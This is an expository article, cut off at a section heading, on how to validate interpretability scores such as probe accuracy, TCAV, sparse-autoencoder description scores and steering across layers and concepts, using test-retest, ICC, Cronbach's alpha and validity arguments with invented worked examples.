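# Validating interpretability measures across layers and concepts

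## Layers, concepts and the scores used to interpret a model

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a neural network, as well as its outputs, to try to find out what the network has learned and how it produces those outputs. Much of this work results in a score, which is a number that a researcher assigns to a layer, direction or unit as evidence that the network represents or uses something. For example, an image classifier might score 0.88 for the concept "striped" at one layer and 0.85 at another. Validating such a score means finding out whether it supports the conclusion people draw from it, which depends on how researchers obtained it.

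### Layers and activations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in the numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list. The list a layer produces for a particular input is its activation for that input. A photograph of a zebra has one activation at each layer, and a photograph of a taxi has different ones, although the network's weights (the numbers fixed in training) stay the same.

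*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) writes the network as two parts, split at layer $l$. The first part, $g_l(x) = a_l$, maps an input $x$ to its activation $a_l$, a vector of $m$ numbers. The second part, $h_l(a_l)$, maps that activation to the output. Some scores use only $a_l$, while others also need $h_l$ because they concern what the rest of the network does with the activation.

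In a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, every layer adds its contribution to a running total called the residual stream. The activation therefore has the same length at every layer, but a given direction may not play the same role throughout, so comparing layers number for number can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), discusses the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate activation straight into the network's output step. This technique can give misleading results for earlier layers because they may organise their information differently from the last one.

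### Specifying a concept by examples

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. A concept doesn't need a name in any human language, though most research deals with concepts that have one. To study a named concept such as "striped", a researcher has to turn the word into data.

The usual way to define a concept is to collect a positive and a negative set of examples. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used photographs of striped objects as the positive set and random photographs as the negative set. The examples need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of the network's output classes. The sets can also be small. One test, on the class "dumbbell", used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

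However, any score computed from the examples reflects whatever separates the two sets, and the label "striped" is only the researcher's guess at what that is. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, grass will separate the sets as well as stripes do. Nicolson and colleagues call one form of this problem entanglement, where a vector labeled "striped" may also encode "red". In a skin-cancer application, they also found that changing the negative set could substantially change the meaning of the resulting vector.

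### Probe accuracy

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations. For "striped", the researcher runs both sets of photographs through the network, records the activation of each at layer $l$, and fits a linear classifier to tell the striped ones from the rest. The score is the share of photographs not used in the fitting that the classifier sorts correctly. With equal numbers of both kinds, guessing gives 50%. According to Nicolson and colleagues, such classifiers typically reach 80 to 95%.

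People use this number to claim that the layer contains information about stripes in a form a linear classifier can read. They also plot it by depth. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear probe as a tool for examining layers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), and observed that linear separability rose steadily towards the output. Kim and colleagues found that the pattern varied by concept. Accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high throughout the network, while accuracy for objects rose in the higher layers. They took the curves as a rough guide to where the network learns each concept.

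Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, writes probe performance as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$. It depends on the probe $g$ and the probe's dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$, as well as on the network $f$ and the data $\mathcal{D}_O$ used to train $f$. He imagines a result of 87.8 and asks whether it is high or low, which can't be answered without something to compare it with.

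The presence of information in a layer also doesn't show that the network uses it. A probe is separate from the network and can read out information that later layers ignore. *Probing the Probing Paradigm (2020)* reports that, on synthetic data, probes recovered a property well above chance even when it varied as random noise irrelevant to the network's task. Barez and colleagues accept probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the network uses it. They also reject concluding from low accuracy that the information is absent. They do consider probes appropriate for comparing how strongly different layers encode a property, which seems right only if a given accuracy means the same thing at each of those layers.

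### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) for concept $c$ at layer $l$, written $v_{c,l}$, is perpendicular to that boundary and points toward the side with the striped examples. A simpler method computes the CAV by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

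The vector can be used to score any photograph. The more closely the photograph's activation at that layer lines up with the vector, the more "striped" the photograph supposedly is. Kim and colleagues used such scores to inspect their vectors. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came out on top, presumably because they are associated with suits and ties. Such rankings rely on the claim that one direction stands for one concept, an instance of the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard this hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, with known counterexamples.

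To connect stripes with the network's answer, Kim and colleagues proposed Testing with CAVs (TCAV). Take a photograph $x$ of a zebra, move its activation a tiny distance along the "striped" vector, and see whether the output for the class "zebra" goes up or down. The rate of change is a directional derivative:

$$S_{c,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(g_l(x) + \epsilon v_{c,l}) - h_{l,k}(g_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(g_l(x)) \cdot v_{c,l}$$

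Here $h_{l,k}$ is the output for class $k$, in this case "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which the derivative is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{c,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[S_{c,k,l}(x) > 0\right]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a photograph that meets the condition in the brackets and 0 otherwise, and $|X_k|$ is the number of photographs. The score takes a concept vector, a class and a set of photographs of that class, and lies between 0 and 1. People read a high value as a sign that the network's "zebra" answer is sensitive to stripes.

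The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each derivative. Suppose the derivatives for five zebra photographs are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.01 and −2.0. The TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8, even though the average derivative is negative. A photograph on which stripes strongly lower the "zebra" output counts only as much as one on which they barely raise it. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take magnitude into account.

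In GoogLeNet, a widely used image classifier, they found that "striped" was important for "zebra", with the texture's influence appearing in the earlier layers. "Dotted" also scored high for "zebra" at one intermediate layer, but a significance test removed it. The test is necessary because even a random set of images yields a vector. They retrained each vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and kept a result only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5, the null baseline.

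### Sparse autoencoder latents and their descriptions

Probes and TCAV start from a concept that somebody chose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the activations alone. It is a small network that rewrites each activation $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} a + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad a \approx Dz$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, and $z$ records how active each one is. The entries of $z$ are the latents, which many authors call features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most of these entries at zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied SAEs with as many as 262,000 latents, with fewer than 60 active at a time.

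These latents have no names at first. Most work on naming them concerns language models, so the example here uses text instead of photographs. A latent might be active on "pinstripe", "tabby" and "zebra crossing". A second language model receives excerpts with the activating words marked and writes a description, perhaps "words for striped things". An autointerpretability score then rates how well that description predicts when the latent is active.

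*SAEBench (2025)*, a set of tests for SAEs, scores a latent's description using 14 passages: 10 random ones, 2 on which the latent was most active, and 2 sampled with a preference for higher activation. A language model acting as judge is given the description and the shuffled passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the judge's accuracy. If the latent was inactive on all 10 random passages, a judge that marked none of the 14 would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly above that baseline. *DLM-Scope (2026)* follows the same general protocol for diffusion language models, testing up to 1,000 latents per SAE.

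An earlier method scores the same description by having a model simulate how strongly the latent responds to each word, then correlating the simulated values with the real ones. Paulo and colleagues introduced alternatives that need less compute, including detection, which tests whether a model can use the description to tell if a whole passage activates the latent, and fuzzing, which tests whether it can tell if the right words are marked. A latent at layer 5, described as responding to feminine pronouns and nouns, scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another at layer 0, with a vague description covering names, places and ideas, among other things, scored 0.68 and 0.56. For 81 descriptions that people had also rated, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so the automatic scores follow human opinion only loosely.

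People use a high score to make the modest claim that a description fits its latent. They also average scores over many latents to make claims about whole SAEs or layers. For instance, Paulo and colleagues report that scores are lower in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that.

### Steering

Steering changes the activation and lets the rest of the network run on:

$$\tilde{a}_l = a_l + \alpha v$$

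The vector $v$ may come from a probe, a difference of averages or an SAE latent, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The researcher then measures the effect on the output. For the "striped" vector, this could be the change in an image classifier's "zebra" output, or how often a language model's text mentions stripes. If the output changes as expected, people conclude that the direction has a causal influence on the behaviour.

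TCAV is close to steering with a vanishingly small push and keeping only the sign of the effect. Real steering takes a step of finite size, so its result means little unless $\alpha$ is given. The same $\alpha$ can also be a much larger relative change at a layer with small activations than at one with large activations. For this reason, Nicolson and colleagues scaled the vectors in their experiments by the average size of the activations at each layer.

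Of the scores described here, steering gives the most direct evidence about whether a model uses a feature. Barez and colleagues discuss a direction associated with refusal, found by comparing prompts that a language model refuses with prompts it answers. Pushing the model's activations along this direction can strongly change how often it refuses. However, the model may also represent refusal elsewhere, and the push may disturb several other features.

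### Property, explanation and score

"The network uses stripes to recognise zebras" is an explanation, a claim about the network that can easily be mistaken for a measurement. Whether it is true depends on a property of the network, namely how its weights turn pictures into answers. A TCAV score of, say, 0.9 is distinct from both the explanation and the property. It is a number that depends on the network and also on the photographs, classifier and layer that the researcher chose.

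In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) formally define a concept as a function that turns an activation into a single number. They separate this function from the phrase that describes the concept and from the measures that rate how faithful or readable the explanation is. This lets them test the measures themselves for reliability (roughly, whether a measure gives consistent results) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to).

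Each of the three can go wrong without the others. For example, a "striped" vector might follow black-and-white contrast instead of stripes. Its TCAV score for "zebra" could then be high and perfectly repeatable even though the explanation was false. Discarding a latent for its low score can also mean missing a real property of the model. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in the language model Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the passages that activate it have no simple description.

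Nicolson and colleagues stress that a CAV concerns one layer, but the explanation about zebras concerns the whole network. Supporting that explanation with CAVs requires scores from several layers and some reason to think those scores can be interpreted together.

### Two concepts at three layers

Suppose a researcher trains probes for "striped" and "wheeled" at three layers of an image classifier and tests each on 100 new photographs. These accuracies are invented:

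| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| wheeled | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

This pattern may reflect changes in the network itself. Stripes, a texture, may become clear by layer 6 and then fade a little as later layers represent whole objects, while wheels keep getting clearer and overtake stripes at layer 9.

But accuracy for both concepts rises by 0.08 between layers 3 and 6. Perhaps layer 6 is easier for a linear classifier to read, whatever the concept. Belinkov notes that probes can recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. The accuracy they reach this way may differ between layers. If it does, scores from the two layers are not directly comparable, and 0.80 at layer 3 might be as good a result as 0.88 at layer 6.

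Some of these differences may also be noise. With 100 photographs, an accuracy near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.035. The apparent decline for stripes after layer 6 is a difference of three photographs, as is the lead of wheels at layer 9. Another hundred photographs could reverse either. The rise for wheels from 0.70 to 0.88 is harder to attribute to chance, though the scale could still account for part of it. The researcher would need more than these six numbers to know which differences come from the network.

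## What consistency a score should show, and why failure matters

To find out which differences between the "striped" and "wheeled" accuracies come from the network, the researcher changes something and checks whether the score changes. Some changes should have no effect on the score, some should move it in a known direction, and some may move it, but only in a pattern she stated in advance.

### Choices that should not matter

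The claim "layer 6 represents stripes" doesn't mention the seed that set the probe's random starting values or the striped photographs the researcher picked. Similarly, a claim about what an SAE latent represents doesn't mention the wording of the prompt or the language model chosen to judge the latent's description. The score should therefore stay nearly the same if the researcher changes any of these. Barez and colleagues call this stability and define it as robustness to "variables that should not affect the results", such as seeds, small changes to settings and paraphrases of the input.

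It isn't always obvious which choices are arbitrary. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) gives a rule for scores computed from trained models, which researchers should apply before looking at the data. If the description of the reported result includes a setting, as in "two-shot accuracy" (accuracy when the prompt contains two solved examples), the setting is part of the question and each value gets its own result. If the description doesn't include the setting and its values are interchangeable, the researcher averages over them.

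Averaging results across different settings can hide a reversal between them. On the 2,365 multiple-choice questions of the ARC-Easy benchmark, Li and Ni found that the language model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. The average of the two settings shows only a 6.4-point lead for Qwen.

By this rule the layer is a named setting, because people report "accuracy at layer 6", but the seed is not. Whether the negative examples are a named setting depends on the claim. If the claim is that layer 6 separates stripes from other textures, the other textures are part of it. But the score should stay consistent when random photographs replace those textures if the claim is only that layer 6 represents stripes. When in doubt, Li and Ni treat a choice as a named setting, since separating two settings that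 agree only loses some statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference).

It is harder to say whether an SAE latent's score should stay the same when the scoring text changes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which examines how autointerpretability scores vary with choices in the scoring procedure, reports that detection scores depend on the corpus. It acknowledges that part of this dependence may be genuine, because a latent can specialise. For example, a latent for legal vocabulary has little to respond to in recipes. That counts against its score only if the description was supposed to hold for text in general.

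### Changes that should move the score

Stability isn't enough, because a procedure that returned 0.85 for everything would be stable. A score should also change when the researcher removes what it is supposed to detect. If she shuffles the labels, so that "striped" is assigned to photographs at random, probe accuracy on new photographs should fall to about 50%. If she replaces the trained weights with random ones, any score offered as evidence of what the network learned should fall clearly, though perhaps not to chance, because probes can recover a lot from untrained networks.

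*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content, because the analysis didn't correct for testing so many places at once. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of the activations correlated at the usual 5% significance level with whether the sentence was positive or negative, and a simple probe also reached "nontrivial" accuracy.

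A correction for the number of tests should remove those correlations. According to the paper, cases are harder when an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with what a random network gives. Beating 50% therefore isn't enough to credit a score to training. For comparison, a researcher can randomise every weight, reset a single block of the network, or use a partly trained copy. Each comparison tests something different about where the score comes from.

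The direction in which a score moves also matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) sets five requirements for SAE metrics and reports two metrics whose scores, at some settings, got worse as the SAE trained, as if training had made the SAE worse.

### Changes that may move the score

A change of layer or concept is different, because no general rule determines how it should affect the score. Layers 3 and 9 perform different computations, so identical scores at both might even be suspicious. Consistency therefore means that scores differ across layers and concepts in the way the explanation implies, not that they are equal. The researcher should write down the differences she expects before computing any scores.

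Suppose she had predicted, before computing the scores in the invented table, that stripes would peak at layer 6 and wheels at layer 9, as they do. If the three layers differed only by independent noise, each would have a one-in-three chance of scoring highest for a given concept. Both guesses would then be right one time in nine, so the match would be only weak support for her prediction. The support would be weaker still if she had noticed the pattern afterwards, since she could probably have explained several of the other eight outcomes too.

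### Reliability and validity

These checks look for what measurement theory, which developed largely around psychological tests, calls reliability and validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of the use of language models as judges, ties reliability to random error, which makes repeated measurements disagree, and validity to systematic error, or bias.

To define reliability, write the observed score for an item, such as a concept at one layer, as

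$$X = T + E$$

where $T$ is the average the item would receive over endless repeats of the procedure and $E$ is the deviation on this occasion. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from $T$:

$$\rho_X = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Psychologists call $T$ the "true score", which is an unfortunate name because $T$ is whatever part of the score repeats, whether or not it reflects the concept being measured. For example, if all the striped photographs show grass, $T$ includes the effect of the grass.

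Reliability also depends on which items the researcher compares. Suppose she scores many concepts at one layer, each with the standard error of 0.035 that comes with 100 photographs, and the concepts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then

$$\rho_X = \frac{0.02^2}{0.02^2 + 0.035^2} \approx 0.25$$

If the true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.10 instead, the same probes with the same error would have a reliability of about 0.89. So a procedure can distinguish easy concepts from hard ones but be nearly useless for ranking concepts of similar difficulty.

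Li and colleagues estimate reliability in three ways, which match the arbitrary choices above. Test-retest reliability comes from repeating the same measurement, subset consistency from using different parts of the data, and inter-rater reliability from using different evaluators. They require a reliability of at least 0.9 for an acceptable measure, though such thresholds are conventions. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, notes that many psychologists ask for 0.70 or 0.80 when comparing groups, and argues that neither figure is convincingly justified.

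Validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures, and no single ratio captures it. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) treats validity as a question of evidence for an interpretation of the score. A probe might be a valid measure of black-and-white contrast but not of stripes. Li and colleagues look for agreement with an accepted measure such as human ratings (concurrent validity), agreement with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and little correlation with measures of different things (divergent validity). They also say that "being reliable is a premise of being valid", because random error weakens the agreement that validity requires.

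### How noise limits what a score can predict

The size of that weakening has a formula. Suppose the researcher wants the probe score $X$ to predict some outcome $Y$, such as how strongly steering with each concept's vector changes the network's output. Assume that the error $E$ is unrelated to both $T$ and $Y$. The error then contributes nothing, on average, to the covariance between score and outcome, so $\text{Cov}(X,Y) = \text{Cov}(T,Y)$. But it does widen the spread of the scores, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads:

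$$r_{XY} = \frac{\text{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_X \sigma_Y} = r_{TY} \cdot \frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X} = r_{TY}\sqrt{\rho_X}$$

Since $r_{TY}$ can't be larger than 1, the correlation can't be larger than $\sqrt{\rho_X}$. With a reliability of 0.25, the limit is 0.5, so even if the concepts' true scores predicted the effect of steering perfectly, the observed scores would account for only a quarter of its variance.

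If the outcome is also noisy, the limit falls further, to $\sqrt{\rho_X \rho_Y}$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of how small language models represent truth, uses this limit when it compares models. If one measure has a reliability of 0.80 and another 0.90, their correlation can't exceed about 0.85, even when both reflect the same structure. The limit matters just as much when comparing layers. If scores at two layers each have a reliability of 0.25, they will correlate at only about 0.25 even when the true scores correlate perfectly.

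Repeating the measurement raises the limit. Averaging $K$ repeats leaves the variance of $T$ as it was and divides the variance of the error by $K$, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

$$\rho_K = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/K} = \frac{K\rho_1}{1 + (K-1)\rho_1}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single measurement. Starting from 0.25:

| Repeats averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with an outcome |
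|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Most of the gain comes early. Going from 10 repeats to 27 nearly triples the work and lifts the limit by only 0.07.

Both formulas require independent errors, a requirement that is easy to violate. Li and Ni computed two scores for how difficult each training image was, and found that when both came from the same training run, their errors correlated at 0.28. Shared error inflates the observed correlation and can push it above the supposed limit. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* therefore treats an agreement above the limit as a sign that the assumptions have failed.

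### From a failed check to an unsupported explanation

Suppose now that a score fails one of these checks. Take the claim that layer 9 represents wheels more clearly than layer 3, on the strength of accuracies of 0.88 and 0.70. The researcher runs the same probes on an untrained copy of the network and gets 0.77 and 0.60, a gap of 0.17 where the trained network had 0.18. The argument against her claim goes as follows:

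1. She credits the difference between the two scores to something the network learned about wheels.
2. The failed check shows that something else, in this case the bare architecture, produces a difference of similar size.
3. The scores alone cannot tell her which of the two produced the difference she observed.
4. So the difference in scores does not support her explanation.

A failed consistency check matters when the variation is of similar size to, or larger than, the difference that the explanation relies on. A new seed nearly always changes a probe's accuracy a little, but a change of 0.01 doesn't threaten a gap of 0.18. The same amount of noise can undermine a claim that relies on a much smaller gap.

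The step about telling the sources apart is a point about probability. Let $D$ be the observed difference, $H$ the explanation and $A$ the alternative. Observing $D$ multiplies the odds of $H$ against $A$ by

$$\frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid A)}$$

If the alternative is about as likely to produce such differences as the explanation is, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds stay about the same. These accuracies are then not evidence that layer 9 represents wheels more clearly, though it may well do so, and a different experiment might show it.

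The remedy for a failure depends on the fault behind it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four faults. Estimation error makes the result depend on the seed or the sample, and ordinary statistics can deal with it. A mismatch between claim and measurement occurs when, for example, a researcher measures whether a probe can read a concept but claims that the network computes it. A comparison with random networks will often expose this. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network badly. The paper considers the fourth fault, non-identifiability, the deepest. It occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More of the same data won't help choose between them, so the researcher has to narrow the explanations she allows or intervene on the network in a more targeted way.

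### Three objections

A score that varies with depth may be correctly measuring real differences between layers. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, a method that reads off which words an activation tends to promote in the model's output. Its readings are most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones converge towards the output. Requiring equally good readings at every layer would rule out a useful method.

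The objection is right about that demand, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The claim about wheels is in doubt because an untrained network reproduced the gap, and that result would be just as damaging if layers 3 and 9 had little in common. The lens readings also don't establish how much of the variation comes from the model. The noisy early readings could mean that early layers hold few such concepts, or that they hold them in a form the lens can't read.

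A second argument for tolerating low reliability is that averaging removes noise. Ellis makes a good case for this in research on groups. In his example, a comparison of two groups that would need 42 people with a perfectly reliable test needs 388 when the reliability is only 0.10, which is a large but feasible sample. Researchers can also correct an observed effect by dividing it by the square root of the reliability, so an effect of 0.40 at a reliability of 0.25 becomes 0.80. Ellis argues that researchers must know the reliability, but that it need not be high.

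This seems right for random error and for claims about many concepts at once. It helps less with a claim about one concept at one layer, and Ellis leaves aside decisions about individuals because others have argued that they call for different standards. Reliability is also hard to estimate. Li and Ni applied the usual correction to their two difficulty scores within each of 100 classes of images, averaging over two seeds. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, with the largest around 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by cautious upper estimates of them.

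Averaging also doesn't remove bias. Suppose the true score is a sum, $T = C + B$, where $C$ reflects the concept and $B$ reflects something else, such as grass. More repeats bring the average closer to $T$ but not to $C$. If $B$ varies as much as $C$ and is unrelated to it, the correlation between score and concept levels off at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, however many repeats the researcher averages. Some apparent repeats don't even remove the noise. If a probe is retrained with new seeds but tested on the same 100 photographs, the error from that choice of photographs is the same every time, so it becomes part of $T$ and makes the score look more reliable than it is. In a synthetic example from Li and Ni, noise shared within one run left an error of 0.44, compared with 0.0007 for independent readings, and no reliability correction could remove it.

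The third objection is that a score can fail overall and still work in a narrower range, such as at layers 6 to 9, or for textures but not objects. This is true, and the researcher may then keep the explanation for that range, but not for the network as a whole. If she picked the range because the score passed there, she needs to test it again on new data, since the score may have passed by chance. If a worthless score has a 5% chance of passing at each of 24 layers, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at one or more layers is $1 - 0.95^{24}$, or about 71%.

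### Consistent and wrong

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin points out that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass his tests for noise and for the ability to distinguish SAEs.

Klein shows with a little algebra how this can happen to a probe. Let $T$ now stand for the concept itself, 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and let $N$ be a nuisance, some other property that the researcher doesn't want to measure, also 0 or 1. Compare the scores

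$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ gives 0 or 0.5 to inputs without the concept and 1 or 1.5 to inputs with it. Both scores therefore rank every positive example above every negative one, so any accuracy measure based on that ranking gives both scores the same result. Neither score contains random error, but $s_2$ changes when only the nuisance changes.

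This happens with real probes too. Klein trained probes to read sentiment about service from a language model's activations on restaurant reviews. In the training data, sentiment about food matched sentiment about service 90% of the time. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, rewriting only a review's comments about food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service.

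The probe trained on striped animals standing on grass could also pass every check. Its accuracy would be about the same across new seeds and new samples from the same collection. It would fall to 50% with shuffled labels and would probably be lower on an untrained network. If grass happened to be easiest to read at layer 6, accuracy would even peak where the researcher had predicted it would for stripes. To catch the mistake, the researcher would need photographs in which stripes and grass don't appear together, such as striped shirts indoors and plain brown horses in a field.

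## Whether a score repeats and agrees with other measures

Repeating a measurement shows a researcher how much a score varies when nothing relevant has changed, though it can't reveal that a probe detects grass instead of stripes. She keeps the network and the concept fixed, changes one arbitrary choice, such as the sample of photographs, and computes the score again. Then she restores that choice and changes another, so she can see which choices affect the score and what to fix. Finally, she compares this variation with the difference she wants to interpret.

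### Four concepts measured twice

Suppose she trains probes for four concepts at one layer of a new image classifier, then repeats the whole procedure with new photographs. The accuracies are again invented:

| Concept | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| furry | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| striped | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| spotted | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| wheeled | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The simplest summary is the test-retest correlation, which is the Pearson correlation between the two columns:

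$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2)}{\sigma_{X_1}\,\sigma_{X_2}}$$

Here it is 0.84. If the errors in the two runs are independent and equally large, $r$ estimates the reliability $\rho_X$ directly.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates the same share of variance by splitting the scores into differences between concepts and differences within them:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

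Two scores that lie 0.04 apart have a variance of $0.04^2/2 = 0.0008$, and this is the variance within every concept in the table. The four averages (0.92, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.74) have a variance of 0.0060. Of that, 0.0004 is leftover error, because averaging two runs only halves the error variance. So

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{0.0056}{0.0056 + 0.0008} \approx 0.88$$

By a common convention, an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good, and anything higher is excellent. Even when the ICC is good, some differences between scores can be too small to distinguish from error. The error in one score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0008} \approx 0.028$, so the error in the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.04. In run 1, "furry" scores 0.18 higher than "wheeled", which is 4.5 standard deviations. "Striped" scores 0.06 higher than "spotted",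 which is only 1.5 standard deviations and therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The correlation and the ICC can also differ widely. If harder photographs had lowered every score in the run 2 column by 0.10, the correlation would still be 0.84, but the ICC would fall to 0.35. A uniform drop doesn't affect how she ranks concepts within one run, but it matters a great deal when she compares her 0.88 for "striped" with a figure from someone else's paper. Some versions of the ICC are unaffected by such shifts, so researchers should name the version they report.

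Raw agreement is a poor substitute for either number. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated explanations of a generative network on seven qualities, such as faithfulness and usefulness. On average, 78% of their ratings agreed to within one point, yet the ICC for a single rater was 0.07. People who give almost everything a 3 or a 4 will mostly agree to within a point, whatever they are rating. Averaging all nine raters raised the ICC to 0.38. The paper attributes the low ICC to differences in how raters with different expertise used the scale. This version of the ICC does count such differences as error, and a version that ignores them would show whether they fully explain the result.

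Cronbach's alpha applies when the researcher splits her data into $J$ parts and adds up the scores from all of them:

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{total}} - \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sigma^2_j}{\sigma^2_{\text{total}}}$$

If the same concepts score high on every part, the variance of the total is much larger than the sum of the parts' variances, and alpha approaches 1. With the two runs above as the parts, the total has a variance of 0.0240 and the runs' variances add up to 0.0131, so alpha is 0.91. This is higher than the correlation of 0.84 because alpha describes the total, which contains twice as much data as either run.

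Alpha depends partly on the number of parts. With ten equally variable parts, it reaches 0.90 even if each pair correlates at only 0.47. A measure that passed at 0.90 is therefore much less reliable when a researcher uses only a tenth of the data.

### Fourteen measures of faithfulness and readability

In 2024, Li and colleagues applied these tests to concept explanations. They examined 14 measures of two properties, using 100 neurons and 100 SAE latents from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model.

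Seven of the measures concern faithfulness, or how well a concept reflects what the model actually does. Each one perturbs the activation and records how much the output changes. The perturbation is either a tiny push along the concept vector $v$ or an ablation, which removes the activation's component along that vector:

$$a' = a - \frac{v^\top a}{v^\top v}\,v$$

The change in output can be a change in the model's loss, its whole distribution over next words, or its score for one word (the predicted word or the correct one).

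The other seven measure readability, or how easily a person can understand the concept. Six of them compute the similarity among the words most strongly tied to the concept. These can be words that activate the concept (the input side) or words that the concept makes the model more likely to produce (the output side). The seventh is the older autointerpretability score, based on simulated activations.

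Li and colleagues ran the measures on 10 batches of text, 327,680 tokens in all. Four measures fell short of their 0.9 threshold:

| Rejected measure | Failed test | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model simulation | Test-retest | The model samples its answers at random |
| Tiny push, change in loss | Subset consistency (alpha) | Training ties the gradient to the loss |
| Word co-occurrence (UCI) | Subset consistency (alpha) | Concepts involve very different word sequences |
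| Word co-occurrence (UMass) | Subset consistency (alpha) | Concepts involve very different word sequences |

The co-occurrence measures can also underrate a concept whose words are related but rarely appear together, and more data wouldn't fix this. One latent was active on "north", "west", "South" and similar words. A measure that compares word embeddings (vectors that place related words close together) ranked it first of the 200 concepts for readability. UCI, which counts how often words appear in the same text, ranked it 172nd, because a passage that mentions one direction often mentions no other.

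The case against the simulation score is weaker. Three people rated the readability of all 200 concepts, and Li and colleagues compared their ratings with the automatic scores using Kendall's $\tau$. For $n$ concepts scored by two measures $X$ and $Y$,

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sgn}(X_i - X_j)\,\text{sgn}(Y_i - Y_j)$$

Without ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The human raters agreed with each other at about 0.77 for the input side. The best automatic measure, based on embeddings, agreed with them at 0.56, and the rejected simulation score at 0.54. So a measure can miss the 0.9 threshold and still agree with human judgement about as well as one that passes. The embedding measure is also cheap and gives the same answer every time, whereas simulation cost around a dollar per concept.

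The measures that passed the threshold may also be less reliable for ranking SAE latents against one another. Latents scored better than neurons on every measure, so scores vary more in a set that mixes the two than in a set of latents alone, and reliability rises with that variation.

### What a correlation of 0.5 between measures implies

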